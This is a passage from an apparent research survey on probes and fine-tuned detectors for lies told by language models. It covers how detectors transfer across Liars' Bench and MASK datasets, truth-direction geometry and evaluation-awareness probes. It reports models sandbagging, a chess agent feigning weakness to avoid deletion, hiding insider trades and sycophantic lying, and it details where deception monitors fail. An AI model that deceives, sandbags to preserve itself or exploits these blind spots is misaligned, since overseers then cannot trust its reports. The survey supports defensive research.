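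The default probe had a mean AUROC of 0.689 over the ten datasets. The best single probe, which the researchers chose on separate samples from three of the datasets, reached 0.721. When they instead picked the best of the specialised probes for each dataset after seeing the results, the mean rose to 0.797. The averages hide large differences between datasets:

| Dataset | Default probe | Best specialised probe |
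|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game (the prompt tells the model to lie) | 0.984 | 0.985 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| MASK, repeating a lie when challenged | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |

The best probe for known facts came from a prompt pair about pressure that contrasts stating an inconvenient truth with giving a more convenient answer. The sandbagging figure also shows how much the results depend on the model, since the default recipe scored above 0.96 on sandbagging in Llama.

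Choosing the best of many probes for each dataset would raise the average even if the probes differed only by luck. Natarajan and colleagues therefore split each dataset in half, chose the best probe on one half and ranked all 16 probes on the other. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance, so the differences between probes are partly real. They also had Gemma produce replies showing each of the 16 kinds of deception. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 of the 16 kinds, compared with 3 expected by chance, and it beat the default probe for 12.

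Many of the specialised probes were near duplicates. The scores of the probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies correlated with one another at 0.84 to 0.97. The probes for overt lies, bluffs, concealment and three other kinds formed a looser group, and the probe for counterfeit evidence resembled none of the rest. The overlapping-directions view predicts roughly this pattern. Probes trained directly on each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten, so the activations allow much better detection than the specialised probes achieved.

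### Lies of different origin: Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) built *Liars' Bench* to test detectors on a wider range of lies. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open-weight models, all written by the models themselves. Its seven datasets differ in what the lie is about and in why the model lies. One of the benchmark's own detectors, the Mean Probe, is a linear probe trained on instruction pairs. Al Zami and colleagues list its AUROCs for Llama-3.3-70B on six of the datasets:

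| Dataset | How the lie arises | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The prompt encourages the model to misdescribe itself | 1.00 |
| Instructed Deception | The prompt tells the model to deceive about a fact | 0.95 |
| Insider Trading | The scenario encourages the model to hide a trade | 0.93 |
| Gender Secret | Fine-tuning makes the model deny knowing the user's gender | 0.45 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | The model gives a wrong answer to a hazardous question | 0.41 |
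| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing a hazardous answer | 0.12 |

The last row is the dataset of denials from the earlier worked example. The probe's performance in the table varies with the reason for lying. It does well where the context encourages deception, as the probe's training prompts do, and fails where the lie comes from the model's own training.

That pattern depends on the layer, however. The scores above come from layer 20 of Llama. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at layer 40, where it ranked the denials of hazardous knowledge well (0.936) but tended to score honest replies as more deceptive than lies on insider trading (0.338). Many directions can separate the instruction pairs, and the one the probe learns detects different lies at different layers.

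Training on real lies instead of instruction pairs doesn't solve the problem. Al Zami and colleagues trained a linear probe on each of six datasets, five from the benchmark plus the instruction pairs, and tested it on the other five. The probes averaged 0.983 on their own kind of lie and 0.732 on the others, and 6 of the 30 transfers were below chance. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) used small neural networks, which can also learn non-linear combinations. Trained on Instructed Deception, these networks averaged 0.99 on that dataset and 0.67 on new kinds of lie. Beyond a few hundred training examples, more data kept improving the scores on familiar lies but slightly lowered those on new ones, perhaps because the networks were fitting the training situation more closely. On Llama, their scores fell least on the Convincing Game, whose prompts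 can also tell the model to lie.

Moustafa and colleagues found that training on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations was not the best choice for any of four Liars' Bench datasets. On denials of hazardous knowledge by Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, most of their probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19. Probes trained on that dataset reached about 0.95, using activations from a follow-up question about whether the last response was deceptive. The activations therefore distinguish these lies from honest replies, although much of the separation in this dataset comes from the wording of the denials.

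Even when replies are worded identically, a detector may not be measuring the model's knowledge. The research group EleutherAI met this problem while competing in Aletheia's Quest, a lie-detection contest held in July 2026. Its researchers took 60 trivia questions that Gemma 3 27B always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired each with the reply "I'm sorry, I don't know the answer to that one." Three other language models, given only these conversations, separated the false denials from the true ones with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Checking whether a smaller model could answer the question gave an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from similar text, so they tend to be able to answer the same questions. On identically worded denials by Llama, Al Zami and colleagues' direction for whether the model knows the answer scored 0.793. That score might reflect Llama's knowledge,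 but it might also reflect how widely known the answers are.

EleutherAI also tested five linear probes on 28 kinds of deceptive and honest conversation. Each probe did very well on at least one dataset and ranked honest replies as more deceptive than lies on at least one other. The group's competition entry relied mainly on a second language model that checked the reply's claims. This method reached a mean AUROC of 0.926 on the validation data without access to activations, and adding internal signals raised it to 0.945.

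Lies that come from fine-tuning raise a further difficulty, since the model may simply have learned a reflex. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models whose written reasoning states the belief that their answers deny. When one of them translates "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses the feminine verb form. When asked about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows and then replies that it doesn't. The median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on these models, where guessing would score 0.5. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe still tended to score lies higher than honest replies, but its threshold barely separated them.

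### Whether the probes detect intent or the prompt

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that instruction-pair probes capture the intent to deceive. They argue that replacing the facts in the training data keeps the intent the same and made little difference to the probes, whereas replacing the prompt changes the intent and made a large difference. But a new prompt also changes the wording, role and tone. Their analysis treats each prompt pair as one value of a single factor, so the 70.6% doesn't separate the effects of these changes. Probes that detected only the after-effects of particular instructions could produce the same figure.

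The default probe may detect something narrower than intent. In one of Natarajan and colleagues' examples from MASK, Gemma plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. An airline executive asks whether Boeing knew about software problems in the 737 MAX before the crashes. Gemma answers truthfully, and the probe flags the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe reacts when a model departs from what its role calls for. This would explain the score of 0.374 on MASK's known facts, where roles often call for lies. It also fits von Klinski and colleagues' finding that probes often track whether an answer follows instructions.

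In a harder test, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model a system prompt that stated the user's gender and told the model to reason about it openly but deny knowing it if asked. These denials are about as clearly intentional as researchers can make them, yet the Goldowsky-Dill probe's AUROC was only 0.68. Another probe, which Cooney and colleagues trained on the token where a model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?", scored between 0.90 and 0.93. So a probe can detect the lie from the model's activations, at least once someone has asked about it. When the researchers trained the standard probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied prompts, its median balanced accuracy on prompted lies fell from 0.84 to 0.81 across the models they tested.

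There is also evidence against the opposite reading, that the probes detect only the prompt. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared scenarios that told Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct to deceive or to be honest with scenarios that only gave it an incentive to deceive. Luikham trained a linear probe on the last prompt token of the instructed scenarios, and it separated deceptive replies from honest ones in the uninstructed scenarios with an AUROC of 0.918. Differences among the uninstructed scenarios probably don't explain this result, because a probe trained and tested on the last prompt token of those scenarios reached only 0.604.

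The two kinds of deception also had similar directions in the reply. Their cosine (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, while unrelated directions would give about 0.01. At the last token of the prompt the cosines were close to zero, so the shared content seems to appear as the model writes its deceptive reply. That content was not specific enough to identify the type of deception. When Luikham trained probes on instructed replies to tell fabrication, omission and honesty apart, they recognised only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications. The result comes from one model, and the score of 0.918 is from the combination of token positions that worked best.

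These probes therefore seem to detect a state that an instruction to deceive produces and that partly recurs when a model deceives without being told to. This state isn't the intent in Thormann's definition, or the gender denials would also have triggered the probe. A better training set would keep the instruction constant. EleutherAI built one difference-in-means probe this way, from cases where a model told to lie did so and cases where it stayed honest, so the prompt alone couldn't distinguish the two. But EleutherAI's final detector used this probe only when a conversation involved tools and the reply contained no factual claim to check.

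### Fine-tuned models that answer "did you lie?"

A whole language model can also be trained as a lie detector. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained models to read a conversation and answer whether the assistant in it had lied, using a single token, A for yes or B for no. Training adjusts weights throughout the model's layers, so the detector isn't limited to a weighted sum of activations, as a linear probe is. If linearity were the main reason probes fail to transfer, these models should transfer better.

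Hopkins and colleagues collected about 200,000 labelled examples in 12 settings. In one, a chess program is told that its developers will delete it if its rating exceeds 1,200, and it then passes over the winning move. In another, earlier examples show the model that a star marks the right option, and it then picks a starred wrong answer and gives other reasons for its choice. Other settings cover denials of ability, agreement with a user's mistaken view, and lies told under pressure, which were taken from the MASK benchmark. The researchers fine-tuned models from Google's Gemma 3 family to detect half of the lie types and tested them on the other half. AUROC on the trained types rose from 0.60 to 0.95. On new types it levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75, barely better than asking the model to identify lies without any fine-tuning. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples,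 and combining more datasets didn't improve detection of new types.

When detectors transferred, they did so between behaviours that were similar on the surface. Training a detector on one form of sycophancy helped it detect other forms. Training on denials of the ability to do ASCII tasks helped with the chess program, since both involve a model claiming or feigning inability. Training on factual lies didn't help with role-play. *Rift* trained a linear probe on lies about geography in Qwen2.5-1.5B, and the probe perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. But every example used the same template, so the probe may have learned the template. A change of topic is therefore a much weaker test of transfer than a change in how or why the model lies.

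Larger models could detect lies without special training in Hopkins and colleagues' settings. Qwen3-235B reached AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99 when prompted to say whether there was a lie. It could read the whole conversation, including any instruction to lie, so these scores don't show that it has an internal signal for deception.

### Explanations of failed transfer

Wrong labels are the most mundane explanation. Suppose that a share e₁ of the examples labelled as lies are honest and a share e₂ of those labelled honest are lies, and that these errors have nothing to do with the detector's scores. Then

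measured AUROC = ½ + (1 − e₁ − e₂)(true AUROC − ½).

Cooney and colleagues had a language model check the Llama examples in Harm-Pressure Choice. It disagreed with 34% of the labels on supposed lies and 13% of those on supposedly honest replies. If all the disputed labels were wrong, a perfect detector would score ½ + 0.53 × ½ ≈ 0.77. Moustafa and colleagues' probes scored close to this (0.75 and 0.82 at two depths) when trained on the Mistral version of the dataset itself. The low scores on this dataset may therefore be due more to its labels than to the detectors.

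Random errors of this kind pull AUROC towards 0.5 but not past it, so they don't explain a score of 0.12, or the 0.95 that Hopkins and colleagues' detectors reached on the types of lie they were trained on. But labels can also be wrong in a consistent way. If a role changes what the model believes, the label "lie" actually marks a change of context. A detector could learn to recognise that change perfectly and still fail on any lie that doesn't involve one. Hopkins and colleagues consider this a possible reason why factual lies and role-play didn't transfer. A GPT-5 judge changed about 25% of their original labels, and 46% of those for a setting in which models favour their own earlier statements.

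Hopkins and colleagues also suggest that a model may have no access to the causes of its own behaviour. In the setting with the star, the computation that chooses the answer responds to the star, but the one that writes the explanation may use only the content of the question. If no information passes between them, the explanation is an honest guess, and training cannot teach the model to report information it doesn't have. This hypothesis would explain why all the models did better when asked whether another AI had lied than when asked about themselves, although a model that is still playing a role might also avoid admitting to a lie. The hypothesis applies mainly to self-reports. It does little to explain why a linear probe fails on denials of knowledge when a probe trained on those denials succeeds.

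Different lies may still have a common representation that narrow training misses. Yoo and Skapars (2026) found evidence for this in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*. They decomposed the training activations of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. A probe restricted to a small subset of these components worked on three unfamiliar datasets almost as well as probes trained on those datasets. Knowing which components to keep is difficult. When a language model chose them by reading the examples that activated each one most and least, the resulting probe made up 78% of the shortfall on insider-trading reports and 25% on sandbagging. The components that transferred seemed to encode a more abstract version of the contrast in the training data than those an ordinary probe weights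 heavily, which seemed to encode surface features of that data.

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that one linear probe trained on all its datasets does well on all of them. This is weak evidence of a shared signal, because a probe with thousands of weights can add up several unrelated signals, one for each kind of lie. A better test leaves one kind of lie out of training. Al Zami and colleagues' probes averaged 0.850 on a left-out dataset when trained on the other five together, compared with 0.732 when trained on one. Excluding the denials of hazardous knowledge raised the 0.850 average to 0.915. Most kinds of lie in this collection therefore share something that a linear probe can find, and the denials are the main exception. These results fit the overlapping-directions view better than either a single direction for all lies or no linear signal.

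Different kinds of lie may share a feature other than deception. Al Zami and colleagues also built a direction without using any deceptive examples. They had Llama play flatterers, cheerleaders and yes-men, then blunt critics and sceptics, and took the difference between the mean activations for the two groups of roles. Excluding the denials, this sycophancy direction transferred across the datasets with an AUROC of 0.936, slightly better than their best contrast between deceptive and honest roles (0.917). On the denials, its AUROC was 0.167.

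## The geometry of truth and lying directions

When a probe trained on one kind of lie fails on another, the model may have no direction common to both, or it may have one that the probe didn't find. Good results on the training data don't show which explanation is right. In one of Jayabahu's experiments on Llama-3.1-8B, two probes trained under different system prompts both identified the secret bit perfectly on trials with allies. On the same set of rival trials, one had an AUROC of 0.080 and the other 0.986. Researchers studying how models represent true and false statements have faced this ambiguity since 2023, and their work provides some geometric tools for dealing with it.

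### Truth and negation

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) gave LLaMA-2 models simple statements such as "The city of Tokyo is in Japan". In the larger models, true and false statements separated along a direction, probes trained on one topic often worked on others, and interventions on the activations made a model treat false statements as true and true ones as false. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) had already objected that earlier truth probes picked up something that only correlates with truth. The probes they rebuilt classified 82.6% of scientific statements correctly, but only 40.8% of negated ones such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training data raised this only to 52.6%. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler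 (2024) traced the failure to a plane in activation space that contains two truth directions. One separates true from false statements in general, while the other reverses when the statement contains a "not". A detector built on the general direction classified simple statements with about 95% accuracy.

A little algebra shows how the two directions produce the failure. Let t be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. The part of the activation that depends on truth is then

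t g + t n q,

where g is the general direction and q the one that depends on negation. Affirmative statements separate along g + q and negated ones along g − q. If g and q are perpendicular and have lengths G and Q, the cosine between those two lines of separation is

(G² − Q²) / (G² + Q²).

When Q is larger than G, the cosine is negative, and a probe trained on affirmative statements ranks false negated statements above true ones. When the lengths are equal, the probe performs at chance on negated statements. When G is larger, the probe transfers to them.

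All three cases can occur in a single model at different depths. In LLaMA-2-13B, Marks and Tegmark found that the direction separating true from false statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations in early layers, then perpendicular to it, and finally the same. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, measured the change in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, q explained about 0.38 of the variance related to truth and g about 0.1. If those shares stand for Q² and G², the cosine is −0.58. Consistent with this, probes trained on affirmative statements at layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near zero on negated ones. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had analysed, the two shares were equal. By the middle layers, g dominated and the probes transferred to negated statements. Poulis and colleagues therefore regard the plane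 as a stage in the model's processing rather than a fixed property of how models represent truth.

The product t n is +1 whenever the statement without any "not" would be true, so it shows whether, say, Paris and France belong together. Marks and Tegmark proposed "close association" as a feature of this kind. The truth of a negated statement is a relation between that association and the word "not". The order of the layers is what you would expect if the model starts from the association and computes truth from it. In that case the general truth direction is a stored relation, provided that later layers read it. Marks and Tegmark's interventions suggest that they do, at least for simple facts.

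In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer one explanation of why training would produce a truth direction. They trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with other false ones. The network memorised individual facts within a few steps. Much later, it learned to separate true from false linearly because this helped it predict the text that followed.

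The direction generalizes less well to statements that the model has to work out. Poulis and colleagues used statements of the form "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on these reached an AUROC of 0.82, but one trained on a two-city version, which a model can solve without counting, scored only 0.57. The harder statements were also longer, which may account for part of the drop. The direction also depends on the prompt. With the question "Is the following correct?" placed before simple facts, the probe directions were almost perpendicular to those found without it.

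### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* proposes that a model contains truth directions at every level of generality, from some that work in all domains to others that work in only one. The researchers tested this on five kinds of truth: definitional (such as statements about triangles), empirical (boiling points), logical (valid inferences), fictional (within the story, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor) and ethical (whether an action is wrong).

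They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model science and mathematics questions neutrally to establish its belief, then asked again with a message from an invented expert who states an answer. The model's answer counts as a lie if it abandons its belief to agree with the expert, which Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct did 8.5% of the time. In the paper's honest example, the expert prefers the answer the model had already given. The model agrees with the expert in both cases, so a probe can't separate them by detecting agreement, but it might still do so by detecting that the expert is wrong.

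The expectation-inverted dataset uses a stranger definition of lying, which depends on what the user asked for. As in the instruction pairs, the prompt tells the model to play a dishonest person, and true or false statements follow. The false statements count as honest because the user asked for them, and the true ones count as lies.

On Llama-3.3-70B, every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own kind of data. Probes trained on one of the five kinds of truth also worked well on the others. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements scored 0.99 on empirical ones. But probes trained on other data scored only about 0.55 on sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying. The probe trained on sycophantic lying scored 0.60 on definitional statements, and the one trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds of truth. The probe trained on all the datasets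 together had none of these failures.

The expectation-inverted result makes sense if ordinary training data confound truth with expectation. Let t again be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let e be +1 if the context calls for the statement and −1 if it doesn't. When a user asks for a fact, the context calls for a true statement, so t = e. A probe trained on such data may learn the sum t + e. In the inverted set e = −t, so the sum is zero for every statement and the AUROC is 0.5, close to the 0.55 observed. A probe trained on the inverted set learns e − t, because a lie in that set is a true statement that the context doesn't call for. On ordinary statements this difference is also zero if the two components are equally strong. If truth is stronger, the probe ranks true statements as lies and its AUROC falls below 0.5.

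This account is incomplete. When a difference-in-means direction from one dataset is tested on the other, the gap between the two classes' average scores is the dot product of the two datasets' directions. That gap is the same whichever dataset is used for training, so both transfers should fall on the same side of chance. The researchers used logistic regression, which also adjusts to other variation in the data and can break this symmetry.

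Von Klinski and colleagues separated truth from compliance more directly, with a test in which the correct answer to a sum breaks a formatting rule. On Llama-3.3-70B, a probe trained on true and false statements, including negated ones, had an AUROC of 0.070 on this test, and a version adapted to conversations had 0.105. Both followed compliance far more than truth. Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe with extra examples in which the system prompt orders the model to give the wrong answer. A correct answer disobeys the prompt in those examples, so the probe can't rely on compliance, just as adding negated statements stops it from relying on association. The new probe had an AUROC of 1.000 on the formatting test.

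That test closely resembles the added examples, so a perfect score is unsurprising. The role-play data are better evidence. When the researchers put correct and incorrect answers under the same persona prompt, the new probe scored 0.976, compared with 0.885 for a similar probe trained without the added examples. The model therefore has a direction for its default belief across these contexts. Most earlier probes missed it because their training data never included cases where following the prompt meant saying something false.

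### Measuring the angle between two probes

If two kinds of truth share a direction, their probes should point the same way. Researchers usually check this with the cosine similarity between the probes, and have often found values near zero. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that this measure is misleading because it treats all dimensions equally, including the thousands along which the activations hardly vary. The activations in this study had 8,192 dimensions, but fewer than 100 accounted for most of the variation. A probe's weights on the remaining dimensions have almost no effect on its scores, but they can dominate the cosine.

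The researchers used the Mahalanobis cosine similarity instead. For two probes with weights w_A and w_B it is

cos_Σ(w_A, w_B) = (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B) / (√(w_Aᵀ Σ w_A) · √(w_Bᵀ Σ w_B)),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations. Its diagonal holds the variance of each coordinate, and the other entries record how pairs of coordinates vary together.

Take two probes in a space of only two dimensions, with weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is

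(1·1 + 3·(−3)) / (√10 · √10) = −8/10 = −0.8,

so they seem to point in nearly opposite directions. Now suppose that the first coordinate has variance 100, the second has variance 0.01, and the two are uncorrelated. The Mahalanobis cosine is

(100·1·1 + 0.01·3·(−3)) / (100·1 + 0.01·9) = 99.91 / 100.09 ≈ 0.998.

The probes differ only on a coordinate that barely changes. A typical activation for these variances, (10, 0.1), scores 10.3 on one probe and 9.7 on the other.

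Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine explained 98% of the variance in transfer AUROC, while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. For instance, definitional and empirical probes had an ordinary cosine near zero but transferred almost perfectly. A low ordinary cosine between two lie probes is therefore poor evidence that the model represents the two kinds of lie separately.

The 98% is less surprising than it looks, because the Mahalanobis cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data (w_Aᵀ Σ w_B is their covariance). If a probe trained on the test domain ranks that domain's examples almost perfectly, any probe whose scores correlate strongly with its scores will rank them well too. Computing the cosine also requires w_B, which comes from labelled examples of the test domain. Researchers can therefore use it to explain why a lie detector transferred or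 failed, but not to predict how the detector will do on a kind of lie that nobody has labelled.

### Removing directions one at a time

High transfer doesn't prove that two domains share everything, because a general direction may hide more specific ones. To find these, the researchers removed directions from the activations and trained new probes on what was left. If v is a probe's direction, scaled to length one, then

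h′ = h − (h · v) v

is the activation without it. No linear probe can recover the projection on v from h′, so the next probe has to find a direction perpendicular to v. The name for repeating this step is iterative nullspace projection.

They first trained probes on all domains together and removed the directions one after another. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on insider-trading reports, and the next four also did well in every domain. They removed these five, then further directions shared by only some domains (the main text and a caption give different counts). Finally, they trained probes on each domain separately. The remaining directions worked well in their own domain but were close to chance in most others.

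A second experiment looked for directions of intermediate generality. It used LEACE, which removes everything a linear probe could use to predict a given label while changing the activations as little as possible. The researchers erased one kind of truth at a time and retrained the probes. The probe for the erased kind fell to chance, as expected, while probes for the other kinds remained near perfect on their own data. When tested on other domains, these probes still worked on some but failed completely on others, depending on which kind of truth had been erased.

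The researchers fitted a simple model to these results in which any group of domains can share a subspace. The fit gave most of the capacity to subspaces shared by three to six domains, such as one for ethical, definitional and logical truth, and little to subspaces shared by all domains or private to one. There is little reason to trust the exact groups, because the model assumes that transfer grows with the amount of shared capacity. But the patchy failures are hard to explain if all kinds of truth rely on a single direction or if each has only its own.

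### Steering and post-training

To find out whether these directions affect behaviour, the researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions. Each question had a correct answer and a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They measured

log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

and recorded how it changed when they added a direction at layer 15. Directions specific to one domain raised it by an average of 0.05, which makes the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. The general direction lowered it by 0.07. Both effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer (+0.10 and −0.11) and almost absent when it favoured the wrong one. The specific directions worked mainly by making the wrong answer less likely. The general direction made both answers more likely, the wrong one more so.

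These effects are small, and none of the directions reliably turned wrong answers into right ones. The test also favours the specific directions, because most came from datasets of facts and the questions were about facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm than the general one. The researchers suggest that the general direction does badly because it mixes factual truth with sycophancy.

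However, Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, report that adding truth directions found by probes reliably changed models' behaviour, and that training on diverse data gave directions that were consistent across domains. So if one general direction fails on one set of questions, that doesn't show that general truth directions never affect a model's output.

Models' representation of sycophantic lying seems to have moved away from that of other falsehoods during post-training, which turns a text predictor into a chat assistant. In the base versions of Llama's 70B and 8B models, probes trained on definitional, empirical, logical and fictional truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies. In the chat versions they scored 0.62 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed the same change, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily. The researchers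 suggest that the new geometry may explain why chat models are more sycophantic, but it could equally be a by-product of whatever training made them so. The base models' 0.74 is already well below the transfer among the ordinary kinds of truth, so post-training probably widened an existing gap.

### Selecting components that transfer

Yoo and Skapars asked a more practical version of the same question: can a better choice of directions make a probe trained on one kind of deception work on another? They computed 100 principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's activations on a training set of 231 role-play answers. To find the components that transfer, they repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on part of the new dataset, and stopped when the improvement fell to 0.001 or less. They fitted the probe's weights only on the role-play data and tested it on examples that the search had not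 used.

Between 8 and 15 components were enough on average. AUROC rose from 0.706 to 0.929 on insider-trading reports and from 0.606 to 0.832 on sandbagging. On a third dataset, in which the model confirms an earlier lie about insider trading, AUROC started at 0.874, which left little room for improvement.

The search used labels from the new dataset, which a detector would not have for an unfamiliar lie, so the higher scores show only what is possible. When a language model chose the components without those labels, the scores were 0.881 and 0.662. Simple rankings did worse. The components with the largest weights in the role-play probe transferred no better than the full probe, and those that best separated honest from deceptive answers in the sandbagging data gave an AUROC below 0.5. An AUROC can fall below 0.5 when a component indicates deception in one dataset and honesty in the other,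 much as the negation-dependent direction reverses between affirmative and negated statements.

The selected components also differ greatly between datasets. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full dataset, no component appeared in all three lists, and the two insider-trading lists had none in common. The lists for insider-trading reports and sandbagging shared three components. According to the language model's descriptions, two of these contrast denial or deflection with giving specific details. This contrast might help detect many lies, but honest people also deny things, so a detector that relies on denials would make the mistakes already seen with denials of hazardous knowledge.

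The lists may exaggerate the differences, since a search of this kind can choose arbitrarily among components that work equally well. Yoo and Skapars also didn't intervene on the components to test whether the model uses them. Taken at face value, their results suggest that role-play lies share some content with each of the other kinds, but not the same content each time.

### A direction the model uses or a sum the probe assembles

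The probe trained on every domain may have found one signal that the model computes once and uses everywhere, or it may have added up separate signals. A probe can easily succeed by adding signals, as the components t and e from the expectation-inverted data show. Suppose a model represents only whether a statement matches its belief (t) and whether the context calls for that statement (e), and a probe learns the score t + 2e.

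| Dataset | Case | t | e | Score t + 2e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary facts | Honest | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Ordinary facts | Lie | −1 | −1 | −3 |
| Expectation-inverted | Counted as honest (false statement) | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Expectation-inverted | Counted as a lie (true statement) | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sycophancy | Honest | +1 | +1 | +3 |
| Sycophancy | Lie | −1 | +1 | +1 |

The score ranks honest answers above lies in each dataset, so its AUROC is 1.0 in all three, although nothing in the model represents honesty itself. Only comparing datasets shows that the score is a sum. A sycophantic lie scores +1, the same as an honest answer in the inverted set, so no single threshold classifies every case correctly. In this example, a probe trained on ordinary facts would also detect sycophantic lies perfectly. The actual probes barely detected them, so real models must have at least one more signal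 for sycophancy.

The five perpendicular general directions rule out the simplest kind of sum, in which each domain contributes exactly one signal of its own. Suppose these signals lay along perpendicular directions d₁ to d_k of equal length. Their sum, v = d₁ + … + d_k, would work in every domain. But the projections of d₁ to d_k on any direction perpendicular to v add up to zero, so they can't all be positive, and no such direction can rank honest answers above lies in every domain. Removing v would therefore leave no second general direction. So either the domains share signals or each has several of its own, and the erasure experiments produced evidence of both.

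A probe that only summed unrelated, domain-specific signals would also perform at chance on a domain left out of training. The five kinds of truth easily pass this test, and the lies that Al Zami and colleagues studied partly pass it. Sycophantic and expectation-inverted lying mostly fail, so the all-domain probe probably detects them by adding signals that the other domains don't need.

The same doubt applies to the general direction in *Truth is Universal*, the work on negation. In a discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether that direction could be a combination of other features that might not occur together in French text, for example. One of the researchers replied that they couldn't rule this out, although the direction had worked on new topics, new types of statement and more realistic scenarios.

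Steering results seem to favour a sum of specific directions over a single direction that the model uses everywhere, since steering along a single such direction should have improved the model's factual answers. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* offers this as one explanation of its results, suggesting that only the specific directions influence what the model writes. Jayabahu's results have a similar pattern. In a Gemma-2-9B model instructed to deceive rivals, adding the direction trained only on allies produced shares of truthful answers from 0.161 to 0.929 on one type of rival trial, depending on how strongly it was added. With the direction trained on both allies and rivals, which detects the truth far better, the share ranged only from 0.365 to 0.524. Jayabahu cautions that either direction might simply favour one of the two possible answers.

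A direction that classifies statements well can also steer the model poorly for a reason unrelated to sums. Marks and Tegmark point out that when another feature's direction isn't perpendicular to the truth direction, logistic regression tilts the probe to cancel the interference. This improves classification but moves the probe away from the direction the model uses. In their experiments, difference-in-means directions classified about as well as other probes and changed the output more. A probe trained on ten datasets has more interference to cancel than one trained on a single dataset, so it may tilt further.

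For simple facts, the evidence favours a truth direction that the model computes and uses, because the direction transfers without extra training and interventions on it change what the model treats as true. The direction found by training on every domain is more likely a sum of signals, some shared by several domains and others specific to one. On this overlapping-directions view, a linear detector could cover many kinds of lie if its training data include the kinds that share little with the rest.

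## Control experiments on evaluation-awareness probes

Researchers can check a truth probe against known facts, but a probe for situational awareness is harder to check because the property depends on which model is running and what is happening in its current conversation. *Taken out of context* (Berglund, Stickland and colleagues, 2023) defines a model as situationally aware if it knows how developers train, test and deploy models like it, can recognise which of these stages it is in, and knows that all this applies to itself. The paper illustrates the last condition by imagining that Brad Pitt wakes up with amnesia and reads in a newspaper that Brad Pitt needs daily medication. He won't look for any, because he doesn't know that the story is about him.

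Situational awareness is relational by definition, because it connects general knowledge about models with this model and this conversation. The text of a prompt doesn't establish whether the model is being tested. A student may paste an exam question into a chat for homework help, and a developer may paste the same question to measure the model's accuracy. A model can also read a transcript of another model's safety test and recognise it as a test without concluding that it is being tested itself. An evaluation-awareness probe therefore has to distinguish the model's awareness of being tested from testing as a topic, just as a deception probe has to distinguish deception by the model from deception as a topic.

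The survey *AI Awareness* (2025) divides situational awareness into recognising the current stage, detecting risks in the environment and adapting decisions to both. Most probing work studies evaluation awareness, which is part of the first, because a model that recognises safety tests could behave well only during them. The data are also easy to collect, since benchmarks supply prompts labelled "evaluation" and logs of real chats supply prompts labelled "deployment". But these labels are based on where a prompt came from, and the model may have classified it differently.

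### The standard probe

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, developed the probing method that later studies follow. They collected 203 yes-or-no questions such as "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" They ran Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on each question twice, once with "yes" filled in as its answer and once with "no", and used the difference between the mean activations at the answer token as the probe's direction. To score a new prompt, they projected the activation at every token onto this direction and averaged the results.

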